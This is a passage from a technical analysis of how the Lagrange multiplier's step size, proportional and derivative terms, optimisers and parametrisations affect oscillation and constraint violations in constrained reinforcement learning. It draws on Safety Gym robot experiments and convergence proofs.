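Lowering α lets the loop tolerate more delay, but it also keeps an unsafe policy above its limit for longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy over-conservative. Researchers who prove convergence usually make λ the slowest-changing part of training, but experiments by Stooke and colleagues suggest that a faster multiplier can hold the cost closer to its limit.

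### Letting the policy settle first

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses an algorithm in which λ learns much more slowly than the policy and critic, so the policy has nearly settled before λ moves much. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023), this was the first algorithm of its kind for constrained problems. Borkar's proof covers policies and value estimates stored in tables.

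Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave a similar proof for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. Both step sizes have to shrink during training, under three conditions:

- The steps of λ and of the policy each add up to infinity, so neither can stall before reaching a solution.
- The squares of the steps have a finite sum, so the noise in the estimates averages out.
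- The ratio α/η falls to zero, so λ looks constant to the policy.

The falling ratio lets Tessler and colleagues split the proof in two. They first hold λ constant and show that the policy settles. Then they treat the policy as always settled and analyze only how λ changes.

A settled policy also makes the violation the right signal for updating λ. Changing λ affects L both directly and through the policy. Once the policy has settled, L is flat in θ, so the effect through the policy is zero and the slope of L in λ is −(J_C − d). This is the envelope theorem, which Borkar borrowed from economics. If the policy is still moving, the measured violation partly reflects older values of λ.

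The one-number model puts the same idea in control terms. A settled policy has x = (r − cλ)/a, and substituting this into the multiplier update gives

λ′ = −(αc²/a)(λ − λ*)

λ then approaches λ* smoothly, covering 63% of the distance in a time of a/(αc²). The policy's own response time is 1/(ηa). Dividing the multiplier's time by the policy's gives ηa²/(αc²), which equals 4ζ². A multiplier much slower than the policy is therefore the same thing as a heavily damped loop, and the damping ratio grows without limit as α/η falls to zero. Such a loop also tolerates delays that are short compared with a/(αc²).

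### The price of a slow multiplier

λ rises by one unit once violations add up to 1/α. The policy that starts at a cost of 60 needs a λ of 3.5. At α = 0.035, it accumulates violations of 100 before λ first reaches that value. At α = 0.00125, the fastest setting without overshoot, it accumulates 2,800. At α = 0.000125, the calculated cost is still above 48 after 330 rounds, the length of a Safety Gym run with the Point robot.

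Stooke and colleagues object to the convergence proofs because many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) agree in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and add that training over-values the constraint once λ has risen too far. They blame the slow multiplier for both problems. In the linear model, however, the problems occur at different step sizes. A multiplier slow enough to satisfy the proofs produces a long violation but no overshoot, and training over-values the constraint only when λ moves too quickly for the policy to keep up.

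The shrinking step sizes in the proofs make the wait even longer. Panda and Bhatnagar make the critic's step size proportional to t^(−0.4), the policy's to t^(−0.6) and the multiplier's to 1/t, where t is the number of time steps so far. After a million time steps, α/η is about 1/250 of its starting value. If the violation stayed constant, λ would rise less between time steps 1,000 and 1,000,000 than in the first 1,000.

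Their theorem guarantees only that at some point in training the gradient of L with respect to the policy becomes small, apart from an error due to the critic's limited accuracy. Halving the permitted squared gradient takes about 5.7 times as many steps. A small gradient means only that the policy has nearly settled for its current λ, so a policy trained on reward alone, with λ at zero, can have a small gradient and break every limit.

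In *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021) analysed a method that updates the policy, critic and multiplier from a single stream of experience. Panda and Bhatnagar describe the result as convergence to the best feasible policy, for policies stored as tables. This guarantee is stronger, but by their comparison, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples.

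Panda and Bhatnagar also tested their algorithms on three Safety Gym tasks. All of the algorithms met the cost limit, but their average rewards were all between −0.01 and zero. On one of these tasks, Point goal, Spoor and colleagues' ordinary Lagrangian training reached a return of 18.76, or about 0.019 per time step. A robot that makes almost no progress on its task is unlikely to drive through many hazards, so meeting the limit is weak evidence that the slow multiplier worked.

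### Raising the gain on Doggo

When Stooke and colleagues raised α by several powers of ten on DoggoGoal2, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns fell at the largest values of α.

To find out why, they compared α = 0.001 with α = 0.1 on DoggoButton1, where the cost limit is 200. Over 40 million time steps, the faster multiplier removed the cost oscillations but led to less reward in the long run. They also plotted u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the gradient's weight on cost, for the first 500 rounds. With the faster multiplier, u jumped back and forth between its extremes. The policy learns almost nothing about the task when u is near 1 and ignores cost when u is near 0.

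For example, if λ starts at 0 and α = 0.1, a violation of 10 raises λ to 1 in one round, which moves u from 0 to 0.5. At α = 0.001, the same violation moves u to only about 0.01.

If the multiplier learns extremely fast, λ switches between zero and its largest permitted value. Yu and colleagues note that for a fixed policy, the multiplier's objective is linear in λ. Its exact minimum is therefore at zero if the measured cost is below the limit, and at the largest permitted λ if the cost is above it. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did, prevents a large λ from causing enormous policy steps, but the direction of those steps still switches.

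Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower returns to this fluctuating control. The cost limit itself is an unlikely explanation, because in one run a proportional term damped most of the cost swings and returns were still high. But the close comparison covers only three settings on one task, and it doesn't measure how much each switch reduces reward.

### Why a larger α can shrink the swings

These results seem to contradict the damping formula, in which a larger α causes more overshoot, but the two cases differ in how the oscillation starts. If someone pulls a mass a fixed distance from its resting point and lets go, a stiffer spring carries it further past that point, but if someone strikes the mass with a hammer, a stiffer spring stops it sooner, so it moves less.

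The earlier calculations started with the policy at a fixed distance from the limit, which is like pulling the mass. A robot that keeps discovering better ways to earn reward receives something more like hammer blows. To model one, suppose the policy is resting at its limit when the reward pressure r suddenly rises by Δr. The multiplier must eventually rise by Δr/c, but at first it stays put and the cost rises at a rate of ηcΔr. Writing e for the violation, the linear model gives

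e″ + ηa e′ + ηαc² e = 0, with e = 0 and e′ = ηcΔr at the start

Without friction, the solution is a sine wave with a height of ηcΔr/ω₀. Since ω₀ = c√(ηα), the height is

peak violation ≈ Δr √(η/α)

Damping multiplies the peak by a factor that falls from 1 with no damping to 0.37 at ζ = 1. When damping is weak, the peak therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√α, as does the length of each swing.

The multiplier follows a similar equation, but it starts at rest, Δr/c below its new target. It therefore overshoots the target by a fraction e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of that distance, and this fraction grows with α. A faster multiplier holds the cost closer to its limit but makes λ overshoot more.

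The loop's first large disturbance probably comes when the robot has barely learned to move. Its cost starts below the limit and λ starts at zero, so there is no penalty in place as the robot learns to seek reward and its cost rises past the limit. The next table starts from that moment and applies the two updates in turn, using the policy whose cost would reach 60 without a penalty. The figures are the linear model's predictions.

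| α | Damping ratio ζ | Peak cost | Peak λ | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.60 | 46 | 3.8 | 186 rounds |
| 0.035 | 0.19 | 35 | 5.4 | 48 rounds |
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 29 | 6.5 | 15 rounds |

If α increased a thousandfold, a lightly damped loop's cost swings would become about 32 times smaller and 32 times shorter. Swings that small would be hard to see in a noisy cost curve, which may be why they seemed to disappear on DoggoGoal2. If the model is right, a log-log plot of cycle length against α should have a slope of about −1/2.

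### When the pressure keeps rising

Reward pressure can also rise gradually as the robot becomes more skilled. If r rises by ρ per round, λ must rise by ρ/c per round to cancel it. The multiplier rises only in response to violations, by α times the violation each round, so the cost settles above its limit by

standing violation = ρ/(αc)

An integral controller leaves no error when the pressure is constant, but it always lags when the pressure drifts steadily. Suppose r rises by 0.01 per round for the policy with a cost limit of 25. The model predicts a standing violation of 0.3 at α = 0.035 and 8 at α = 0.00125. The smaller α, which avoids overshoot, would therefore hold the cost at 33 for as long as the drift continued. A proportional term would not help, because the violation is constant and the term would add only a constant amount to λ.

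### Noise and delay limit the useful gain

Neither the step response nor the drift formula gives any reason to stop raising α, because both leave out noise. If each measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, the linear model predicts that noise makes the true cost swing with a standard deviation of

cσ√(α/(2a))

The error due to noise grows with α, whereas the standing violation from drift shrinks. The next table combines the two for the same policy, with a drift of 0.01 per round and a σ of 10. The typical cost error is the square root of the sum of the squared standing violation and the variance due to noise.

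| α | Violation from drift | Cost swing from noise | Typical cost error | λ swing from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.0074 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.035 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The cost error is smallest at α = 0.0074, about six times the setting without overshoot and about a fifth of the faster one. Doubling the speed of the drift would make the best α about 1.6 times larger, and doubling the strength of the noise would make it about 1.6 times smaller. No single value of α can suit every stage of training, because the drift probably slows as the policy runs out of new ways to earn reward.

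Noise probably caused much of the control swings on DoggoButton1. Each round contained about 13,300 time steps, so roughly 13 episodes of 1,000 steps ended in it. If the costs of single episodes varied by 100, the average of 13 would typically differ from the true cost by about 28. The update multiplies that error by α and adds it to λ.

Delay also limits how large α can be, because a larger α reduces the delay margin. With a four-round delay, the policy in the table would no longer settle once α reached about 0.025. Collecting more episodes per batch reduces the noise but takes longer, so the robot learns more between updates of λ and the drift per round increases.

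### Do the proofs describe deep reinforcement learning?

Tessler and colleagues did not follow their own conditions closely when they trained simulated robots. They set the multiplier's step size α to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the policy's step size η to 3 × 10⁻⁴, so λ did learn more slowly than the policy. They also shrank α to avoid oscillations, but only by one part in a billion at a time. Even if they did this at every one of the million time steps, α would end just 0.1% below its starting value, so the ratio α/η was almost constant. The critic's step size was half the policy's, although the proof requires the critic to learn fastest.

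The results are mixed. The robots had to keep their average motor torque under 25%. After a million time steps, three of the six were slightly over, with the worst at 26.7%, and a four-legged robot called Ant was at 15.2%. If λ had settled at a positive value, the torque should have been close to 25%. The robots that were over may have needed more training. Ant's result may have a different cause, because fixed penalties of 0.1 and 100 both brought its torque to about 17%. If its behaviour hardly changes over such a wide range of λ, it would be hard to bring its torque to 25% even with a well-tuned multiplier.

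In a separate grid-world task, where a rover has to avoid rocks, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 to shorten the early stage of training. Choosing an initial value this way makes a slow multiplier less of a drawback, but only if the designer has a rough idea of λ* in advance.

Spoor and colleagues also used constant step sizes, 0.035 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy and critic. The multiplier's step size is more than 100 times larger, but λ didn't necessarily learn faster, because λ and the network's parameters have different units and the policy received up to 40 update iterations in each epoch. Which one learns faster depends on how long the policy takes to settle compared with how long λ takes to change appreciably.

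A regular oscillation in a training log suggests that λ is not much slower than the policy. In the linear model, the ratio of λ's response time to the policy's is 4ζ², where ζ is the damping ratio. The loop can oscillate only if ζ is below 1, which means that λ's response time is less than four times the policy's. The proofs assume that this ratio grows without limit. Spoor and colleagues saw notable oscillations in λ under gradient ascent, which suggests that their policies did not settle between changes in λ.

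They nevertheless interpret their results as support for Borkar's convergence theorem, because the final return and cost matched those of the best fixed multiplier on two of the four tasks. These returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training and over ten runs. A running sum brings the average cost close to the limit even when the policy keeps oscillating. On Goal1, one of the two matching tasks, the policy still violated the limit in 47.3% of the time steps after first reaching it. Convergence of the average therefore describes this result better than convergence of the policy.

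In more recent theory, *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) still gives the multiplier its own step size in a three-timescale algorithm. In practice, designers still have to find a suitable step size by trial and error. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that two common Lagrangian methods, including the one from Tessler and colleagues, are sensitive to this choice and often train unstably or sacrifice too much reward or safety.

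The right speed also depends on whether training itself has to be safe. Stooke and colleagues want every policy during training to respect the limit, which matters for a physical robot that can damage its surroundings or wear out. Spoor and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods are meant to meet the limit only in the long run, so a designer can save the best policy found during training and deploy it.

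Leaving the penalty low at first may even help. On Spoor and colleagues' Button1 and Push1 tasks, policies earned more reward with an automatically adjusted λ that started near zero than with the best fixed λ. With the adjusted λ, they learned to earn reward first and reduced their cost afterwards. Tessler and colleagues similarly warn that a large penalty at the start can trap a policy in safe behaviour that never accomplishes the task. In a simulator, where early violations harm nobody, this is a reason to accept a slower multiplier. On a physical robot, early violations have real consequences, which favours a larger α and batches with enough episodes to limit the noise.

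## Does the description hold for real training code?

The calculations so far assume that each round adds α times the violation to λ, and that the policy always responds to λ in the same way. Real code can update λ differently, and a neural network policy's response to λ varies.

OmniSafe's PID code comes close to the textbook controller. Each round, it adds the violation times the integral gain to a running total, then sets the total to zero if it is negative. If the proportional and derivative gains are zero and there is no upper cap, λ equals this total, so the code implements the integral controller described earlier.

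Unless the user turns on one of two normalisation options, the code caps λ but lets the total keep growing, which causes integrator windup again, this time at the top of the range instead of the bottom. Suppose the maximum is 10, α is 0.035, and the cost stays at 60 for 100 rounds under a limit of 25. The total reaches 122.5 while λ stays at 10. If the cost then drops to 15, the total falls by 0.35 a round, and λ stays at its maximum for another 321 rounds.

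OmniSafe's documentation doesn't always match its code. The documented formula for the PID class adds the whole PID output to the previous λ, which would sum the violations twice. In the one-number model, integral control of that kind makes the swings grow at any gain. The code correctly sets λ equal to the PID output. The text of OmniSafe's guide to Lagrangian methods puts the multiplier update after the policy updates, but the guide's list of function calls puts it before them. That order can decide whether swings shrink or grow, as the earlier calculation of a stale round showed.

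### Adam

OmniSafe's standard multiplier code stores λ as a trainable parameter, like a weight in a neural network, and the user chooses an optimiser for it by name. The result is an integral controller if the user chooses plain gradient ascent, but not if they choose Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks.

Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the step size. For λ, the gradient is the violation. If the violation is 2 in every round, both the average and the root of the average square are 2, so their ratio is 1. If the violation is always 20, the ratio is again 1. At a step size of 0.035, λ changes as follows:

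| Constant violation | Rise in λ per round, plain | Rise in λ per round, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.035 |

The averages also make each update depend on past violations. Under Adam's usual settings, the gradient average covers roughly the last 10 rounds and the squared-gradient average roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the violation is 20 for 50 rounds and then changes to −2, so that the policy is slightly safer than required. Plain gradient ascent starts to lower λ at once. Adam keeps raising it for another 22 rounds, from 1.75 to about 2.00, because the old violations of 20 still outweigh the new ones in the gradient average.

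Adam affects oscillation partly through its memory of recent gradients, which adds lag and weakens the damping. For the invented policy that starts at a cost of 60, the swings die out under plain gradient ascent at any α below 7.8. Averaging the violations as Adam does, but without dividing by their size, lowers that threshold to about 0.017.

Near a settled policy, Adam acts like an integral controller whose gain is the step size divided by the typical size of past violations. When past violations are typically larger than 1, the gain is lower than under plain gradient ascent. A first violation of 35 gives a gain of 0.001, so λ needs at least 100 rounds to reach the 3.5 that this policy requires.

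As the violations shrink, the gain rises, and the policy may never settle. In the linear model, the gain passes the threshold of 0.017 when the typical violation falls to about 2. Smaller swings then grow and larger ones shrink, which would eventually keep the cost moving between about 22 and 28, but this would take thousands of rounds because the average of the squares changes so slowly. Noise also counts towards the typical violation, so if the measured cost has a random error of 10, the gain never rises above 0.0035 and stays below the threshold.

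### Multipliers that cannot go negative

Instead of a floor at zero, code can store an unrestricted number w and compute a positive λ from it. One choice is the softplus function, λ = log(1 + eʷ), which is close to zero for very negative w and close to w for large w. Another is λ = eʷ, so that w is the logarithm of λ. If each round adds α times the violation to w, the running sum is in w, and the effect on λ depends on the slope of the function:

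| Current λ | Effective gain, softplus | Effective gain, λ = eʷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10α | 0.1α |
| 1 | 0.63α | α |
| 3.5 | 0.97α | 3.5α |
| 10 | 1.00α | 10α |

If the code takes the gradient with respect to w, the slope enters twice, and each factor in the table is squared.

Softplus never raises the gain, so it should slightly reduce oscillation near a settled policy, mainly when λ* is small. The logarithmic version reduces oscillation when λ* is below 1 and increases it when λ* is above 1. For the policy that needs a λ of 3.5, the logarithmic version lowers the damping ratio at α = 0.035 from 0.19 to 0.10. Its advantage is that the gain rises and falls with λ*, so it adjusts automatically to the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues made that adjustment by hand.

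Both versions bring back windup, because w has no lower bound. In the earlier example of a cautious policy that suddenly starts to rush, w would need the same 29 rounds to recover, and λ would be practically zero for most of that time.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

In the one-number model, dividing the policy gradient by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, makes the loop less steady, even though the share of the weight on cost, u = λ/(1 + λ), rises more and more slowly as λ grows.

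Near the resting point, the policy update becomes

x′ = (η/(1 + λ*)) × (−a(x − x*) − c(λ − λ*))

The division weakens both the push from λ and the pull of the reward, which supplies all the damping. This has the same effect as a smaller policy step size. Since the damping ratio is proportional to √η, it falls by a factor of √(1 + λ*). With λ* at 3.5, that factor is about 2.1, and the ratio drops from 0.19 to 0.09.

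The division worsens control more when the disturbance is large. However large λ becomes, the policy in the example can now lower its cost by only about 0.5 a round. By calculation, the cost takes almost 80 rounds to fall from 60 to 25 instead of 13, and λ climbs to about 48 instead of 10. The cost then keeps falling to zero. A designer can compensate with a larger policy step size, and the division still protects against a sudden huge policy step.

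The division matters less if the code trains the policy with Adam. Adam's updates depend little on the overall size of the gradient, so with or without the division, the policy responds mainly to u, the balance between reward and cost.

### A plant that changes as it learns

The reward curvature a, the cost slope c and the policy step size η are constants in the one-number model, but the quantities they represent all change during training.

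A robot that learns to drive faster may enter more hazards for the same change in its parameters. If c doubles, the damping ratio halves, and the largest α without overshoot falls to a quarter of its earlier value. An α that caused no overshoot early in training can therefore cause oscillation later.

Response times also change. Suppose a policy takes a risky shortcut with probability p, and training adjusts p through a logistic function, as is usual with neural networks. A plain gradient step changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)², so the policy responds about 160 times more slowly when p is 0.98 than when p is 0.5. A policy that almost always takes the shortcut is therefore very slow to abandon it, and λ keeps growing in the meantime.

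Clipping puts a ceiling on the policy's speed. OmniSafe's guide lists two such limits for PPO, the clipping range and an option that stops an update once the new policy differs too much from the old one. Suppose the cost starts D above its limit and can fall by at most v a round. It needs D/v rounds to reach the limit, during which the violations add up to D²/(2v), so

λ at the limit ≈ αD²/(2v)

With D = 35, v = 1 and α = 0.035, λ peaks at about 21. Doubling D quadruples that peak, whereas in a linear system the peak would only double. Large disturbances therefore cause much more overshoot than a test with small ones would suggest, and a small enough swing never triggers clipping.

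Negative curvature is more serious, because it turns friction into a force that feeds the swings. The reward has this shape if each further step towards boldness gains more than the last. Centorrino and colleagues give an example in *SPPID*. They minimise x₁²/2 − x₂²/2 while requiring 2x₂ = 0. A separate limit on x₁ plays no part near the solution. The constraint makes x₂ = 0 the right answer, but the loss curves downwards in x₂. Under integral control with a gain of 1, x₂ obeys

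x₂″ − x₂′ + 4x₂ = 0

The minus sign in front of x₂′ means the friction is negative, and each swing is about five times as large as the one a full cycle earlier. Centorrino and colleagues prove that integral control fails on this kind of problem for every gain. A proportional term adds positive curvature in the direction of the constraint, and here any proportional gain above 0.25 makes x₂ settle if it starts close to the solution. With a proportional gain of 1, the coefficient of x₂′ becomes 3 and the damping ratio becomes 0.75.

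A linear analysis is still useful near a settled policy, where the curvature, slope and speed hardly change from one cycle to the next. It also predicts the direction of effects. For example, more lag in the loop weakens the damping, and a larger α shortens the cycles. But it is not enough to predict whether a particular run will oscillate or to choose α, because both depend on numbers that differ between tasks and that nobody knows in advance.

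An engineer would normally measure those numbers with a step test, in which they hold λ fixed until the cost settles, raise λ a little, and record how far and how fast the cost moves. For a policy that is still learning, the measurements would apply to only one stage of training.

### Several limits at once

A task with several cost limits has a multiplier for each. Each multiplier sums the violations of its own limit, but they all act on the same policy, so a change in one affects the costs used to update the others.

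Suppose two costs have gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 between them, so lowering one cost also lowers the other. When both costs are too high, both multipliers rise and push the policy in similar directions. In the linear model, the pair then behaves like a single multiplier with an α 1.8 times as large. When one cost is too high and the other too low, the pushes mostly cancel, and the pair behaves as if α were 0.2 times as large. The costs oscillate together three times as fast as they oscillate in opposite directions. If the two limits conflict, with a cosine of −0.8, the oscillation in opposite directions is the faster one, and training is slow to correct two violations that occur at the same time.

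Redundant limits raise the gain even if α stays the same. Ten nearly identical limits act like one limit with ten times the α. Their individual multipliers become arbitrary, since only the total affects the policy.

Even unrelated constraints can need different step sizes. In *SPPID*, Centorrino and colleagues find that when each constraint depends on a separate variable, each oscillates at a frequency proportional to its slope. If one constrained quantity responds to the policy ten times as strongly as another, its cycles are a tenth as long, and a single step size α will be too large for the first or too small for the second. Dividing each multiplier's α by the square of its constraint's slope would equalise the frequencies if the slopes were known.

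A derivative term also brings the frequencies closer together. In tests with equality constraints and slopes that differed by up to a factor of 1,000, it let a simulation with fixed time steps converge when it would otherwise have diverged. For inequality constraints such as cost limits, Centorrino and colleagues say that designing a full PID controller with proven convergence is an open problem. OmniSafe's PID code applies a derivative term to cost limits anyway, but only when the cost is rising.

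### A multiplier for every state

When a neural network outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state s, gradient ascent on its weights no longer gives each state its own running sum. For a small step, the change in the multiplier at state s is

Δλ(s) = α × average over states s′ of K(s, s′) × violation at s′

Here K(s, s′) is the dot product of the gradients of λ(s) and λ(s′) with respect to the weights, so it measures how much training the network on one state changes its output for the other. Each multiplier therefore accumulates a weighted sum of violations from many states.

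Suppose state A is inside a hazard and has a violation of 10, while state B, next to it, is safe and has a violation of −1. K is 1 between a state and itself and 0.5 between A and B, the step size is 0.1, and both multipliers start at 0.5. With a separate running sum for each state, A's multiplier would rise to 1.5 and B's would fall to 0.4. With gradient ascent on the network, A's rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (10 − 0.5) = 1.45, and B's rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 + 5) = 0.9. B's multiplier nearly doubles even though its cost is below the limit.

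*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called ALaM to prevent this. It first calculates the value that each multiplier should have after the update,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

where F(s) is the violation at s and ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty that ALaM also adds to the policy's objective. It then trains the network to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the example, the first training step gives the same result as gradient ascent, 1.45 and 0.9. The next steps correct the error at B, and after five steps, the number used in the ALaM experiments, the multipliers are about 1.50 and 0.43.

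The benefit depends on keeping the targets fixed during those steps. The formula for the practical algorithm computes the target from the network's current output, so if the code recalculated the target after every step, each step would repeat gradient ascent wherever the target is above zero. In the experiments, a version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of the regression oscillated more.

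Another difficulty is that the low cost limit lets a multiplier rise far faster than it can fall. ALaM's experiments measure F(s) by the expected discounted cost from state s, which is never negative. With a limit of zero, no multiplier could ever fall, so the experiments set the limit at 0.1. At the largest permitted ρ of 5, a target can fall by at most 0.5 per update, but it can rise by several hundred if the robot is expected to spend a long time in a hazard. This asymmetry favours safety but can make the policy over-conservative.

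### What the 2026 proofs assume

Four papers from 2026 prove convergence for multiplier updates that they treat as feedback or stabilise with a quadratic penalty. Each proof depends on conditions that neural network training does not meet.

| Work | Problem | Updates | Covers plain gradient ascent on λ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unified* | Strongly convex loss, linear equality constraints | Continuous time, exact gradients | Yes |
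| *SPPID* | Convex loss and inequality constraints, linear equality constraints | Continuous time, exact gradients | Not for inequality constraints |
| Liu and colleagues | Convex loss, linear constraints | Rounds, with an error bound for noisy estimates | No |
| ALaM | Concave reward return, convex cost at every state | Rounds, each with a fully optimised policy | No |

*Unified* has the strongest result for a pure integrator, the exponential convergence from any starting point mentioned earlier. The proof also requires that no constraint repeats or combines others, so it doesn't cover problems with the redundant limits described above. It doesn't establish how many swings occur during convergence, and because the result is for continuous time, it carries over to training in rounds only if the steps are small enough.

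*SPPID* covers inequality constraints, but its controller needs a proportional term. It sets λ to the stored total plus a multiple of the current violation, or to zero if that sum is negative, then moves the stored total towards λ. When λ is zero, the total shrinks towards zero, which prevents windup. For convex problems in which some solution strictly satisfies every inequality, every run converges to the set of solutions. For nonlinear equality constraints without convexity, Centorrino and colleagues prove convergence only when the run starts close to a solution and the proportional gain is large enough.

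Liu and colleagues use almost the same controller in discrete rounds and focus on noise. The policy trains with the corrected λ, while the stored total moves only part of the way towards it, so one unusual batch has less effect on later rounds. If the stored total is 2, the violation is −25 and the multiple is 0.1, the corrected λ is max(0, 2 − 2.5) = 0, and the penalty on cost disappears immediately. If the stored total moves a fifth of the way to 0, it falls to 1.6. For nonconvex problems, Liu and colleagues show only that this correction is a sensible measure of error near a solution. Their experiments cover resource allocation, pricing and fair ranking, not reinforcement learning.

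ALaM's theorem describes the multipliers and policies that a safe reinforcement learning algorithm would produce if the network could represent any multiplier function exactly and the policy reached its optimum before each multiplier update. The second condition removes the policy's slow response, which causes most of the overshoot described so far.

The quadratic penalty removes the remaining risk, which is correcting too far in one round. In the one-number model with a fully settled policy, plain gradient ascent multiplies the error in λ by 1 − αc²/a each round. For the policy that starts at a cost of 60, with a = 0.1 and c = 1, the error changes sign without shrinking at α = 0.2. When the penalty coefficient ρ equals the step size α, the factor becomes a/(a + ρc²), which is one third at ρ = 0.2 and lies between 0 and 1 for any positive ρ. But ALaM's experiments allow only 200 policy updates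 between multiplier updates, so the policy is never exactly at its optimum, and the theorem doesn't limit how far away it may be.

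## Do experiments bear the diagnosis out?

If the cost swings because the training loop has too little damping, adding damping should reduce the swings. A proportional term in the multiplier update adds damping without changing how the policy learns or where the cost settles. Three studies of simulated robots compare multipliers with and without this term. The first found a clear benefit, while the two later ones found mixed results with settings that made the term much weaker.

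### How a proportional term adds friction

Write g for the violation J_C − d, and β for the proportional gain, which many papers call K_P. The multiplier becomes

λ = βg + α × (sum of all violations so far)

Stooke and colleagues use its rate of change, λ′ = αg + βg′. With the loss f = −J_R and a policy step size of 1, the policy moves at x′ = −∇f − λ∇g. Differentiating gives

x″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g) x′ − λ′∇g

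The violation changes only when the parameters change, so g′ = ∇gᵀx′. Substituting this and the formula for λ′ gives

x″ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ) x′ + αg∇g = 0

This is Platt and Barr's oscillator with β∇g∇gᵀ added to the damping matrix A. The new term removes energy at the rate β(g′)², which is never negative. The added damping is strongest when the cost changes fastest, and it has no effect on policy changes that don't change the cost. Both g and g′ are zero at rest, so the term doesn't move the resting points.

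This update produces the same curvature term, βg∇²g, as a quadratic penalty, because A contains λ∇²g and λ now includes βg. Stooke and colleagues prefer the update because the term can reduce the friction, but they attribute it only to the penalty. For an equality constraint, experiments on either method are therefore also evidence about the other.

In the one-number model, the damping ratio becomes

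ζ = ((a + βc²)/2c) √(η/α)

For the policy that starts at a cost of 60, with α = 0.035, a β of 0.1 doubles ζ from 0.19 to 0.38, and a β of 0.43 raises it to 1. At β = 0.43, the calculated cost falls no lower than 23.5, compared with 6 under integral control alone. The multiplier also behaves differently, jumping to about 16 in the first round, when the violation is largest, and falling to about 5 by the time the cost reaches its limit.

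A proportional term can therefore reduce violations in two ways, by responding sooner to the first violation and by damping later swings. Only the damping tests the diagnosis, so a plot in which the swings shrink is stronger evidence than a lower total of violations.

### Proportional control on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo on DoggoButton1 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, with α = 0.01. Without a proportional term, both the cost and the return oscillated. Setting β to 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. Their plots show individual runs, so averaging did not hide the oscillations.

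On DoggoGoal2, they tried β = 0.25 and β = 1 over a wide range of α. Most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise when α was above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high when α was below 0.1. The returns matter because a penalty that made the robot too cautious to do its task well would also have reduced its violations.

They then compared the same two proportional gains with integral control on four tasks, PointGoal1 (limit 25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200), averaging four runs for each setting. Their measure adds up the violations from every training round above the limit, so safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones. Proportional control improved this measure on every task when α was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. The linear model predicts a weaker benefit at larger α because, at a fixed β, the damping ratio falls as 1/√α.

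The summed violations in these comparisons don't separate the early response from the later damping. The results appear as curves without numerical spreads, and four runs per setting is few for such noisy training. All the experiments used only PPO, with gains that Stooke's group chose by hand.

Their derivative term is a less direct test. In the one-number model, adding γg′ to λ gives

(1 + ηγc²) x″ + ηa x′ + ηαc² (x − x*) = 0

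The derivative term therefore adds mass instead of friction. The same sudden push moves a heavier mass less, so when the robot suddenly finds a new way to earn reward, the cost should rise more slowly and overshoot its limit by less. But the added mass also lowers the damping ratio, so any later oscillation should take more cycles to die out.

To test the response to a sudden change, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit in the middle of training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With a derivative term, the cost climbed more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. This is consistent with the derivative term acting as added mass if λ fell to its floor of zero during the climb, as it would after a large enough rise in the limit. Without the floor, the model predicts more overshoot, because a heavier mass on the same spring has a lower damping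 ratio. The result supports using derivative control in practice but provides little evidence about whether missing friction caused the original swings.

### A smoother multiplier, but not always fewer violations

In October 2025, Spoor and colleagues published a more sceptical assessment. They trained the Point robot on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, and compared gradient ascent with a proportional-integral multiplier over six runs. They plotted λ as well as return and cost. Even in smoothed averages of several runs, λ oscillated under gradient ascent, while the proportional-integral version kept it much steadier on all four tasks.

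The violations followed a different pattern. The table gives the share of time steps with a violation after the cost first reached the limit, and each method's best return within the limit.

| Task | Violations, gradient ascent | Violations, proportional-integral | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
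| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | None |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

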